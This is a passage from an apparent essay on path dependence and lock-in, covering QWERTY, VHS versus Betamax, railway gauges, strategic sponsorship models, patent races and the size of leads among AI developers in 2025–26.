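This rebuts the claim that QWERTY won because of a lucky typing contest, but not David's argument about training, which Puffert says Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but did not show that any did so while QWERTY was taking over. Rival manufacturers all ended up making QWERTY machines, but they would have done so whether QWERTY was the best layout or merely had the most typists, just as Pólya's urn and a biased coin can produce the same sequence of results.

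David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, complained that his critics had become obsessed with whether QWERTY is the best keyboard today. To show path dependence, he wrote, a historian has to establish that several stable paths were open, and that whatever selected one of them had little to do with the consequences that interest us now. He called such a selection a historical accident, and added that it need not be irrational or even unpredictable.

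He also argued that a fair comparison should count the costs over QWERTY's whole history, including the decades of manual typewriters. And because theory doesn't guarantee that markets with positive feedback choose the best option, he thought that anyone who claims they did should have to prove it. The first point is sound, but the second is only about who should provide evidence and isn't evidence itself. His critics were also responding to a claim he had made, since his 1985 article called QWERTY the wrong system.

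### Would QWERTY win again?

Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, explains the layout without appealing to luck. In Sholes's machine, 44 typebars hung in a circle beneath the paper, and neighbouring bars tended to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. With 26 letters and only 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. In QWERTY, these are nearly always letters that seldom occur together in English, such as H and N.

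Kay counted how often pairs of neighbouring letters came up in *A Tale of Two Cities*:

| Layout | Risky pairs | Roughly one in every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

It is fairer to compare QWERTY with an alphabetical layout than with Dvorak's, because Sholes started with an alphabetical layout and Dvorak designed his keyboard for later machines. Kay concluded that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit, and he titled another paper *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins*.

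Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined about 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers. The letters show that both inventors wanted fast typing, which contradicts the legend that they meant to slow typists down. No letter states the rule about rare pairs, which Galbraith and Kay think the inventors kept as a trade secret. The evidence for the rule is therefore the layout itself. It is fairly convincing, because an alphabetical keyboard would have produced about 60 times as many risky pairs.

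Kay's claim that QWERTY "always wins" is too strong. His counts measure how well a layout suited one machine, not how buyers chose between machines, and Osborne's speed on the Caligraph suggests that other combinations of machine and layout worked well too. Galbraith and Kay also found other layouts that would have avoided jams about as well, such as QWERTY with V and J swapped. If Sholes had built the same machine again, he would probably have arrived at a layout that avoided jams, but not necessarily QWERTY.

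Around 1900, typewriters that let typists see what they were typing began to replace Sholes's design. These machines could still jam, but keeping rare letter pairs on neighbouring bars mattered less. QWERTY stayed in use, and Galbraith and Kay suggest this was because it lets typists alternate hands, which is faster than using the same hand twice in a row. Their test covers only the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triplets in English, and does not account for how far the fingers move. David's explanation, that people had already learned QWERTY, would hold even without this advantage. In 2011, Kay thought his evidence supported David, because QWERTY had solved a serious problem that later went away.

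Keyboards in other languages offer a partial rerun of the choice of layout. French AZERTY, German QWERTZ and Italian QZERTY each move a few letters so that neighbouring type bars carry pairs that are rare in that language. Spanish typists got plain QWERTY, which suited their language badly. In one Spanish novel, Kay found 1,330 occurrences of the four pairs that distinguish QWERTY from the other versions, compared with none for AZERTY's four. He suspects that Spanish typists got QWERTY because manufacturers thought the Spanish market too small for its own layout and because Americans dominated the export trade. By this measure the worse keyboard won in Spanish, but anyone who knew where the typewriters came from could have predicted it.

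QWERTY's dominance of English-language keyboards became predictable some time between the late 1870s and the 1890s. Sholes and Densmore were still discussing changes to the keyboard in 1877. By 1888, an early history of the typewriter treated the machine as almost synonymous with Remington, so Remington's QWERTY layout was the favourite, although Caligraph typists were still claiming speed records.

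### VHS against Betamax

Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS were similar but incompatible home video recorders, both modelled on an earlier Sony machine for schools and businesses. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, reconstructed the contest between the two formats from company records, trade newspapers and interviews. The last column below gives Beta's share of their combined production each year.

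| Year | Event | Beta's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Sony launches Betamax in Japan with one-hour tapes | 100% |
| 1976 | JVC launches VHS in October with two-hour tapes | 61% |
| 1977 | JVC's much larger parent, Matsushita, adopts VHS and agrees to supply the American company RCA | 56% |
| 1978 | VHS overtakes Beta | 40% |
| 1981 | Annual production of both formats roughly doubles | 32% |
| 1984 | Zenith, the leading American television brand, switches from Beta to VHS | 20% |
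| 1988 | Beta production has almost ended | 0.3% |

Beta's production rose every year until 1984, even as its share fell.

VHS won despite Beta's early lead. By the end of 1977, manufacturers had made 619,000 Beta machines and 449,000 VHS machines. In the urn model with a feedback exponent of 2 and equally attractive options, Beta would have been practically certain to win with a lead of that size, so VHS must have had some advantage that outweighed the lead.

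Liebowitz and Margolis emphasise VHS's advantage in recording time. RCA had tested 200 of its own recorders with American customers in 1974 and concluded that customers needed at least two hours, so it turned Betamax down. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and doubled the recording time to four hours within two months. Sony had matched JVC's two-hour tapes in five months, but it did not match the four-hour machine until March 1979. Cusumano and colleagues regard the longer recording time as one of several temporary advantages. Liebowitz later argued that it was permanent, because the larger VHS cassette held more tape, which allowed a better picture for any given recording time.

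Licensing also favoured VHS. Sony refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, and turned Hitachi away in July 1975. JVC supplied finished machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and let its partners help improve the format. By 1983–84, 40 companies were in the VHS group and 12 in the Beta group. Matsushita also invested heavily in factories. In 1978, the VHS companies could make 126,000 machines a month and the Beta companies 65,000.

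These two explanations are hard to separate. RCA wanted longer recordings, low prices and large volumes, and Matsushita offered all three. RCA paid Matsushita $100 less per machine than Zenith paid Sony.

Rental films explain the end of the contest between VHS and Beta better than its beginning. Arthur used them to illustrate increasing returns, arguing that shops stocked more films in the more common format, which led more people to buy that format. But VHS overtook Beta in 1978, when three quarters of American VCR owners bought no recorded tapes. The rental business took off in the 1980s, and Cusumano and colleagues think Beta might have survived as a second format without it.

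A calculation from the yearly production figures fits this timing. From 1978 to 1984, the ratio of VHS to Beta production rose about as fast as the ratio of their cumulative totals raised to the power 0.8. On this pattern, VHS would have outsold Beta by about 1.65 to 1 if their cumulative totals had been equal. If the pattern had continued, the production ratio in 1985 would have been just under 4 to 1, but it was 12 to 1. The estimate is crude because it rests on seven data points and because VHS gained brands and films in the same years as it gained users.

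Buyers also tried to guess which format would win. Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, fitted a model of buyers and producers to the American market from 1981 to 1988. Network effects accounted for at least 70% to 87% of VHS's sales advantage in each year, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the early 1980s, these effects came mainly from the expectation that VHS would grow faster, rather than from the number of machines already in use.

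Cusumano and colleagues allow chance some role but attribute the result mainly to deliberate decisions. Deliberate decisions can still be contingent, since Sony's managers could have accepted Hitachi's offer and an outside forecaster could not have known that they wouldn't. Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimates that Beta would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had pushed its recorders aggressively early on. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, found no point of no return in simulations of the same market, provided that Sony could gain a large enough advantage. Both results depend on how well the models capture what buyers would have done, and both involve a substantial change of strategy, not a trivial accident.

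#### Was Betamax better?

Betamax may have had a slightly better picture, but the evidence is unclear. Cusumano and colleagues say that the VHS picture was no better and may have been worse, and that neither format held a lasting lead in picture quality, price or features. JVC's staff objected to Matsushita's four-hour machine because it sacrificed picture quality, and JVC didn't sell one under its own name until 1979. Many buyers evidently preferred the longer recording time. Puffert, who defends path dependence, accepts that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that Betamax was not the better system for consumers.

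#### When could an observer have known?

In April 1975, an informed observer would probably have picked Sony to win, since it had the only format ready and good enough for a mass market. Even in the summer of 1976, officials at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, who were talking to both companies, favoured Betamax and suggested that JVC adopt it.

The balance changed in 1977. After RCA made a deal with Matsushita, other American brands, including General Electric and Magnavox, joined the VHS group because they expected RCA's format to dominate. Even while most new machines were still Betas, an observer who followed these agreements could have judged VHS the likely winner. By the end of 1978 VHS was clearly ahead. It was harder to foresee that Beta would disappear, because its sales kept growing and few people expected the boom in rented films. The winner was unpredictable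 when Betamax was launched but fairly predictable about three years later, a decade before Beta production ended.

### Mistakes with a measurable cost

Railways provide clearer examples of lasting inefficiency than keyboards or video recorders. Most of the waste came from having several track gauges rather than from Stephenson's gauge being slightly too narrow. By the 1870s, North America had six gauges in wide use, because early builders were thinking of local traffic and didn't foresee a continental network. Once long-distance traffic grew, the companies cooperated and standardised quickly. Spain had built a large network in its own gauge before the drawbacks became apparent, and it hasn't converted because doing so would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert notes that wherever a region standardised, it chose one of the earliest gauges. A forecaster could have predicted this, but a region's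 first gauge often depended on who happened to build its first line. For example, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway became the model for many later lines, and Stephenson's rivals for the job had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

Britain's small coal wagons were an inefficient outcome that was easy to predict. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915, and they lasted until after the Second World War. Puffert cites an estimate that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. Another researcher estimated much smaller gains, but assumed that ownership and regulation, which were a large part of the problem, would stay the same. Collieries owned many of the wagons, the railways had to carry them or pay compensation, and replacing a few saved little. The small wagons disappeared after the government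 nationalised the coal industry and the railways.

Even when the better technology wins, it can win late, so a forecaster who picks the right winner may still be badly wrong about the date. *Estimating the Costs of Standardization* examines how cinemas and film distributors moved from 35mm film to digital. Cinemas had little reason to buy digital projectors until there were digital films to show, which distributors had little reason to supply until cinemas had the projectors. Because of the resulting delay, the industry and its customers lost 16% of the gains that the best possible timing would have produced.

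### How often does it happen?

Nobody can tell from these cases how often markets settle on a worse technology, because QWERTY and Betamax became famous for seeming to show a worse product winning. Liebowitz and Margolis have their own favourite examples, such as Windows replacing DOS, which had replaced the older CP/M. They say nobody has demonstrated a case in which people kept an inferior standard even though switching would have been worth the cost. The coal wagons may be such a case, but nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the law and the ownership sooner.

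The contests that matter most to a forecaster are probably the least famous. When two equally good products compete and one wins by accident, nobody has much to complain about, and few economists write about it. When an option loses before engineers have developed it, nobody can measure how good it would have become. That problem affects the history of nuclear power. The economist Robin Cowan argued that reactors adapted from submarines gained an early lead in engineering experience over designs that might have been better. The makers of compact discs and DVDs agreed on a standard before they started selling, so there was no contest to record.

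To estimate how often the winner is unpredictable, researchers would have to list contests as they begin, including the dull ones, and record forecasts before the results are known. Historians who start from the winners can still learn when each result became clear. For VHS, the early sign was which companies signed agreements in 1977, when sales figures still suggested Beta would win.

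## Can a strategic player make the winner predictable?

Deals, price cuts and new factories helped VHS beat Betamax, but Arthur's model of a race between two technologies leaves out such efforts to win. Real companies often understand the feedback and act on it. In *Increasing Returns*, a page on his website, Arthur says a company may get ahead "by chance or clever strategy". He quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched the programming language Java on the basis of Arthur's ideas.

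### The price of winning

Suppose that in Arthur's race, either technology locks in once it leads by 20 adoptions, and that A now has an owner who persuades one in ten of the firms that would have bought B to buy A instead. On average, 55 of every 100 firms then choose A. By the formula for a biased random walk, this raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 98%. The race lasts about 193 adoptions on average, and one in 20 of those is a conversion, so the owner has to convert only about ten firms.

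Ten conversions are enough because each one raises A's chance by 5 percentage points, just as swapping the first buyer did.

The cost depends on how the owner goes about it. When the technologies are level, a firm that prefers B needs just over 2 points to change its mind, and every adopter in A's lead reduces that by 0.1. These are the average costs of four policies, in the same points that measure each firm's payoff:

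| Policy of A's owner | Cost | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every buyer of A 1 point | about 160 | 75% |
| Convert one in ten of B's buyers | 14 | 98% |
| Pay every buyer just enough to win over B's buyers, until A is 20 ahead | 21 | 100% |
| Convert all of B's buyers, until A is 20 ahead | 10.5 | 100% |

A large payment offered briefly costs much less in total than a small one offered for a long time, because it ends the race after 20 sales. The owner doesn't need to know which firms prefer B, since paying every firm only doubles the cost.

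All this assumes that B's owner does nothing. If B's owner also converts one in ten of A's buyers, the odds return to 50% and the race returns to its original average length. Each owner spends about 40 points, and neither gains an advantage.

### Selling below cost

Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, studied technologies with sponsors, owners who have a reason to invest in promoting them. A sponsor can use penetration pricing, selling cheaply at first, even below cost, to win customers who will attract others. How much two rival sponsors will spend depends on what the market is worth to the winner. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their survey of the field, *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain the logic using a model with one group of early buyers and one of late buyers.

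Suppose A costs $4 to make now and $8 later, while B costs $6 now and $5 later. Late buyers will pay up to $10 for whichever technology the early buyers chose. If nobody owns either technology and both sell at cost, early buyers choose A because it is cheaper now, and late buyers follow, although B would have cost $1 less over the two periods.

Now suppose each technology has an owner, and whichever owner loses the early buyers leaves the market. A's owner expects to earn $2 on each late buyer, so it will charge an early buyer as little as $2. B's owner expects to earn $5 on each late buyer, so it will go as low as $1. B wins by charging just under $2. It loses $4 on each early sale, earns $5 on each late one, and keeps $1, which is its cost advantage.

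If B's later cost were $6, the two technologies would cost the same in total. Both owners would go down to $2, and the winner would make no profit. Competition for the monopoly would transfer its entire value to the early buyers. The model also wouldn't determine who wins.

With owners, a forecaster needs to know the two sides' costs, not the order in which customers arrive. The winner is therefore predictable if one side is clearly stronger over the whole contest, but if the two are close, a small error about either side's costs can reverse the forecast.

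The stronger side doesn't always win, though. In Katz and Shapiro's version, the loser of the first round stays and limits what the winner can charge later. An owner with low future costs then benefits from both its own low costs and its rival's high ones. For example, suppose A costs $4 now and $7 later, B costs $7 now and $5 later, and late buyers value joining the early ones at $3. If A's owner wins the early buyers, it can earn only $1 later, so it won't charge less than $3 now. B's owner could earn $5 later, so it will charge as little as $2 now. B wins, although it costs $1 more in total.

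A sponsored technology can also beat a better one that nobody owns, because no seller of the unowned technology could recover the losses from low early prices. Farrell and Klemperer think that future efficiency usually has too little influence on early prices, because companies have to foresee distant profits and fund early losses before those profits arrive. Very low prices may also attract people who take the product and never use it.

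Learning by doing creates a similar contest, because each sale lowers a company's future costs and denies its rival the same experience. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) modelled two companies selling to one buyer after another. They found conditions under which the leader becomes more likely to win the next sale as its lead grows. Under those conditions, both companies would be better off if neither could learn, because they lose more from the added competition than they gain from learning. Cabral and Riordan also constructed cases in which a lead doesn't reinforce itself.

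Buyers can be strategic too. A large repeat customer has good reason to keep a second supplier in business. *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-By-Doing and Strategic Buyers* (Sweeting, Jia and colleagues, 2021) added buyers who care about the prices they will face later. Even modest foresight of this kind eliminated many of the model's possible outcomes and made it unlikely that one seller would dominate.

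### Getting people to expect a win

A company that everyone expects to win may not need low prices. Suppose A and B each cost $5 to make. A is worth $12 to each user if everyone uses it. B is worth $13 to each user if everyone uses it, but only $6 to someone who uses it alone. If buyers are convinced that A will win, B's owner can offer a single buyer a gain of at most $1, by selling at cost. A's owner can therefore charge $11, which gives buyers the same $1 gain, and still keep every customer. If they had all bought B at cost, each would have gained $8.

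If people's expectations stayed the same, B would have to be worth more than $12 to a lone user, twice its present value, to displace A. This reasoning is behind the rule of thumb from Andy Grove, Intel's former chief executive, that a challenger has to be "ten times better".

Farrell and Klemperer list many ways to influence expectations. Companies boast about their sales, announce products early, license a second supplier as a promise not to raise prices, and court customers whom others are likely to copy. In theory, a newcomer could promise everyone a refund if too few people joined, so that each buyer could accept without worrying about whether others would. Such contracts are rare, perhaps because buyers doubt that a failing company could pay.

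Expectations can make a winner predictable even if it isn't the better product. But outsiders have trouble measuring expectations, and a rival can undermine them with its own announcements.

### Would an owner rescue the better technology?

Liebowitz and Margolis think ownership protects markets against bad lock-in. If a technology would be worth more than its rival once people adopted it, its owner can spend some of that future value on getting them to start using it.

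Arthur's example of identical buyers shows how an owner could change which technology wins. A is worth 10 to each buyer plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of A, while B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for every earlier adopter of B, so if B has no owner, nobody chooses it. An owner of B could pay the first buyer 6 to choose it, the second 5.7, and 0.3 less each time after that. After 20 buyers and a total of 63, the owner could stop paying. The owner could then charge the next 80 buyers up to 948 in total before any of them preferred A, so the strategy would be very profitable if A had no owner to respond.

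Owning a technology gives someone a motive to correct a market's mistake, and that motive is sometimes enough. The argument is strongest when the better technology already exists and its owner can collect the later gains. Neither was true of typewriter keyboards in the 1880s. Farrell and Klemperer remark that protecting the chance of a better layout would have required something like a patent that let August Dvorak's grandparents pay typists to wait. The owner of the worse technology may also have more money or more influence over expectations.

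### Whoever orders the list

A website's owner can steer a market by choosing what customers see first, without paying any of them. In MusicLab's list experiment, an early lead gave a song a better position as well as a higher download count.

Suppose the top position doubles a song's chance of attracting a listener. Half of the listeners who try song A download it, compared with 40% for song B. If the site sorts by downloads and B is ahead, B gets 0.8 downloads for every 0.5 that A would get at equal popularity, so its lead grows. If the site sorts by quality, A gets 1.0 for every 0.4 that B gets, whichever song is ahead, and A eventually catches up.

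Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues proved in *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* that, in Krumme's model of MusicLab, sorting songs by quality eventually gives the best song the whole market. They also simulated 400 runs with 50 songs and 20,000 listening decisions each. The best song always got the most downloads when the site sorted by quality, but results varied widely when it sorted by popularity. The site can estimate each song's quality from the share of its listeners who download it, so it doesn't need to know the quality in advance.

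Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested the idea on 1,621 people, using ten science news stories instead of songs. Each person picked one story, read it, and chose whether to recommend it. The researchers presented the list in four ways, using four separate worlds of about 100 people for each. In half of the worlds, bars showed how many recommendations each story had so far.

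| Order of the list | Bars shown | Average share of the top story | Different winners in four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yes | 50% | 4 |
| Quality | Yes | 35% | 2 |
| Quality | No | 27% | 3 |
| Random | No | 19% | 4 |

With the bars visible, market shares were more predictable when the site sorted stories by quality than when it sorted them by popularity (p < 0.01). The two stories that won under the quality order were about equally good, while two of the four winners under the popularity order were not among the best.

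The random lists had stable market shares but no stable winner, because the top stories were nearly tied and each world produced only about 40 recommendations. Showing people the crowd's choices may therefore have made the winner easier to predict if the site sorted by quality, but four worlds per condition are too few to be sure. The researchers also estimated quality by pooling data from all 16 worlds, whereas a real website has data from only one.

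The result also depends on what the designer wants. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, simulated a site that ordered songs to get as many downloads as possible from the next visitor. This ordering barely reduced predictability when the appeal of a song's title was unrelated to its quality. When the best songs had the least appealing titles, the site still got more downloads than it would have by sorting songs by popularity, but the results became less predictable.

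A designer who can't measure quality directly may have to rely partly on popularity. In a model from *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018), some reliance on popularity raised the average quality of people's choices only when they looked a moderate way down the ranked list. In that case, quality was highest when about 30% of choices were based on popularity. When people looked at nearly everything or only at the very top, any reliance on popularity tended to lower average quality.

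### What a player needs

A company, a government or perhaps an AI system can use foresight to turn an unstable process into a predictable win. It has to act early, know roughly where the process tips, have the means to influence it, and face no equal rival.

Acting early saves a great deal of money. In Arthur's race, A's owner can guarantee a win at the start for 10.5 points. If the owner waits until B is 40 ahead, the owner must pay every buyer until B's lead falls to 20, and then keep paying B's natural customers for some time, for a total of about 102 points.

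A latecomer has better prospects if the market is growing fast, since most eventual customers haven't chosen yet. It can also make its product compatible with the leader's, so that customers lose nothing by switching. Farrell and Klemperer mention that the word processor WordPerfect sought compatibility with WordStar, then the leader, and later resisted compatibility with its own challengers. Besen and Farrell (1994) explain in *Choosing How to Compete* that the choice of whether to be compatible determines whether companies fight to set a standard or compete within one.

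**Knowing the tipping point** matters less for a rich player, who can keep paying for a while longer when unsure. If A's owner wrongly believes that a lead of 15 is enough and stops there, A still wins 87.5% of the time. Misunderstanding the feedback itself is a worse mistake. Farrell and Klemperer cite a suggestion that Sony priced Betamax without foreseeing the effect of film rentals.

A leading company's ability to secure its win depends partly on its patience. In models that Farrell and Klemperer review, a leader that cares mainly about immediate profit raises its prices and loses market share, while one that gives more weight to the future keeps its prices low and extends its lead.

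**Facing no equal rival** is the hardest condition to meet, because a market worth steering attracts others who want to steer it. A player can still win most of the time against a weaker rival. If A's owner converts one in 10 of B's buyers and B's owner converts one in 20 of A's, A wins 88% of the time.

In early 1996, most people browsed the web with Netscape. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and in March it persuaded AOL, the largest American online service, to adopt it in return for a place on the Windows desktop. Farrell and Klemperer mention AOL when discussing large groups that get the best deals because they can lead others to a new standard. Internet Explorer overtook Netscape within about three years. Microsoft was late, but most future web users were not yet online, and Netscape had less money and no operating system. In 2001, an appeals court ruled that several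 of Microsoft's agreements, including the one with AOL, had broken antitrust law.

The case fits Liebowitz and Margolis's view in *Dismal Science Fictions* that a head start can be overcome. It doesn't show whether Internet Explorer won through quality or through Microsoft's control of Windows, because both improved its chances at the same time.

Microsoft tried again with Windows Phone, which it launched in late 2010, three years after the first iPhone. It paid developers to write apps and bought Nokia's phone business in 2014, but wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase a year later. Microsoft understood network effects well and had plenty of money, but so did Apple and Google, and they already had the users and the apps.

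### Predictable to whom?

A steered race can look like a fair one from outside. In the example where A's owner converts one in ten of B's buyers, B is still ahead after 50 adoptions about one time in five. At the start, A's owner knows that A will almost certainly win, while a bystander who knows that one of the two owners has such a plan, but not which, can only give each side a 50% chance.

Bystanders can't reliably infer the plan from prices either. Cabral and Riordan (1997), in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*, found that a company can try to drive out a rival without selling below cost, and can sell below cost without trying to drive anyone out. Bystanders learn more by finding out who has the motive and money, and which large customers have already signed. A player can rely on its own forecast only if it has checked the same things about its rivals. Two owners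 who each secretly plan to convert one buyer in ten may both think they have a 98% chance of winning.

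## Do leads in technology races grow or shrink?

Netscape lost a large lead in web browsers within about three years, while Apple and Google kept theirs in phones. These companies were competing for customers, but companies and governments also race to develop new technologies. How hard each side works in such a race depends partly on the gap between them. A competitor that falls behind may speed up, carry on as before or give up. A small early lead can decide the winner if these reactions widen the gap, but it hardly matters if they close it.

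### When the follower gives up

Economists usually study this with patent races, in which the first to make a discovery takes nearly all the profit. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues imagined two equally capable firms, with firm A starting one day before firm B. Each firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. One firm alone would expect to make money, but if both kept going until one succeeded, both would expect to lose it.

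B never starts, even though its chance of winning would be almost as good as A's. The longer a firm has worked, the closer it is to a discovery, and at some point it would expect a profit even if its rival never quit. A reaches that point a day before B does. A will then never quit, and B, which still expects a loss, has to leave. B can work this out on the first day, so A's one-day lead is enough to win the race.

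This depends on B being unable to overtake A in experience. Suppose instead that the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. B may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which can put it so far ahead that A quits. B therefore has a reason to compete, at least for a while.

B can also catch up if A finds out about B's work only after a delay. In a version that Fudenberg and colleagues describe, firms advance in steps, and neither sees how fast the other is going until the period is over. Suppose the patent is worth 20. In each period, a firm can take one step at a cost of 1, take two steps at a cost of 3, or drop out. The model then gives these results:

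| Steps left (leader, follower) | What the leader does | What the follower does | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 50% |
| 3 and 4 | Takes two steps 57% of the time, otherwise one | Quits 89% of the time, otherwise takes two steps | 3% |
| 3 and 5 | Takes one step at a time | Quits | 0% |

A one-step lead is worth nearly as much as winning the race. Competing firms spend heavily while they are level, but once one is clearly ahead, it slows down and saves money. Secrecy keeps followers in the race. If the firms learned about each other's progress twice as fast, the follower would give up when it was half as far behind.

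### When both keep running

In many races, the follower still has reason to keep competing. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models such a race, in which progress depends partly on luck and both sides adjust their effort as they go. In the model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race.

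A modest difference in effort can greatly change how much a lead improves a side's chance of winning. Suppose one of two sides takes each step, and the first to get ten steps ahead wins. When they are level, each is equally likely to take the next step.

| Who takes the next step when one side is ahead | Leader's chance of winning from 1 step ahead | From 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The leader, 60% of the time | 67% | 94% |
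| Either side, equally often | 55% | 75% |
| The follower, 60% of the time | 50% | 56% |

When the follower works harder, even a lead halfway to victory is worth little.

In experiments, people only partly behave as the theory predicts. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, the economist Daniel Zizzo ran Harris and Vickers's race in a laboratory. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and followers did not drop out as the gap widened. In another experiment, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that people tried hardest when they were tied, as the theory predicts.

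In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found mainly that a race between two firms tends to move towards whichever state gives them the larger combined payoff. Suppose two level firms earn 4 each, while a dominant firm earns 10 and its rival earns 1. A firm that is slightly ahead gains 6 by becoming dominant, while its rival gains only 3 by drawing level. The leader therefore has more reason to work, and the gap tends to widen. But if customers or regulators held the dominant firm's profit down to 6 and the rival earned nothing, the leader would gain only 2 by becoming dominant and the follower would gain 4 by drawing level, so the gap would tend to close.

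Races also tend to drift towards states in which both firms can relax, because their costs are lower there. Budd and colleagues also found cases in which the laggard works harder although profits favour the leader, because each firm's effort depends on where it expects the race to go. The theory therefore gives no general rule for whether leads grow or shrink, and a forecaster has to look at the particular race.

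### What else moves the gap

Effort is only part of it. Followers have several advantages that cost them little:

- **Imitation.** A finished product shows that the thing is possible and often how it works.
- **Leaks and spies.** A stolen design can save years, and the leader has more worth stealing.
- **Staff.** Engineers who change employers take what they know with them.
- **Cheaper second attempts.** The leader pays for the dead ends, and the follower can skip most of them.
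- **Diminishing returns.** If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the follower is still picking easy ones while the leader struggles.

Leaders can extend their lead. Their revenue pays for more research, their users generate data and report faults, and their workers learn by doing. A few technologies also help to develop their own successors. Engineers design new computer chips on computers, for example, so better chips make the next generation easier to design.

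A follower can close in quickly, as the Soviet Union did in the race for nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, 49 months later. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The gap fell to about 37 months for the two-stage hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in November 1952 and the Soviet Union in November 1955. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile over its full range, 15 months before the United States did.

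In 1960 the United States still had around ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But a few dozen bombs were enough to make attacking the Soviet Union extremely risky, so the ratio mattered less than it would have between tank armies. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but it had few bombs at first and didn't try to use them to stop the Soviet programme.

### How far apart are AI developers?

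OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the strongest public language model on most comparisons for about a year. Since then no company has stayed in front for so long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ordered by release date, these models took the top score between April 2025 and March 2026:

| Release | Model | Developer | Score | Margin over the previous best |
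|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 | |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 0.2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 3.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 1.7 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |

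The lead changed hands six times in eight months. Several of these changes may not be real, because each score has a margin of error of several points. In April 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were nearly tied, with scores within about four points of each other.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are further behind, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with a score that Google had passed five months earlier.

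The lag is larger on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

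Researchers disagree on whether the gap between open and closed AI models has been growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, finds that it was widest, at nearly ten months, just one month earlier. On that index, the gap had fallen to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. Because the measurements are so inconsistent, the safest conclusion is that the lag has stayed between two and ten months for about two years.

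A stable lag suggests that the forces shrinking a lead and those widening it have been roughly in balance. Second attempts take less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had six months earlier, and by Epoch AI's rough estimates it took about one eighty-sixth of the computing power to train. Grok 4 may be an unusually inefficient point of comparison, since GPT-5 beat it within a month with an estimated eighth of the computing power. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation.

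On the other hand, revenue buys computing power, and revenue growth has accelerated. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But this growth didn't always favour the leader. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic's was growing tenfold. At Anthropic's rate, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's revenue would catch up in a little over two years.

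All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Companies also have models they haven't released, so the real gaps could be larger or smaller.

### AI that speeds up AI research

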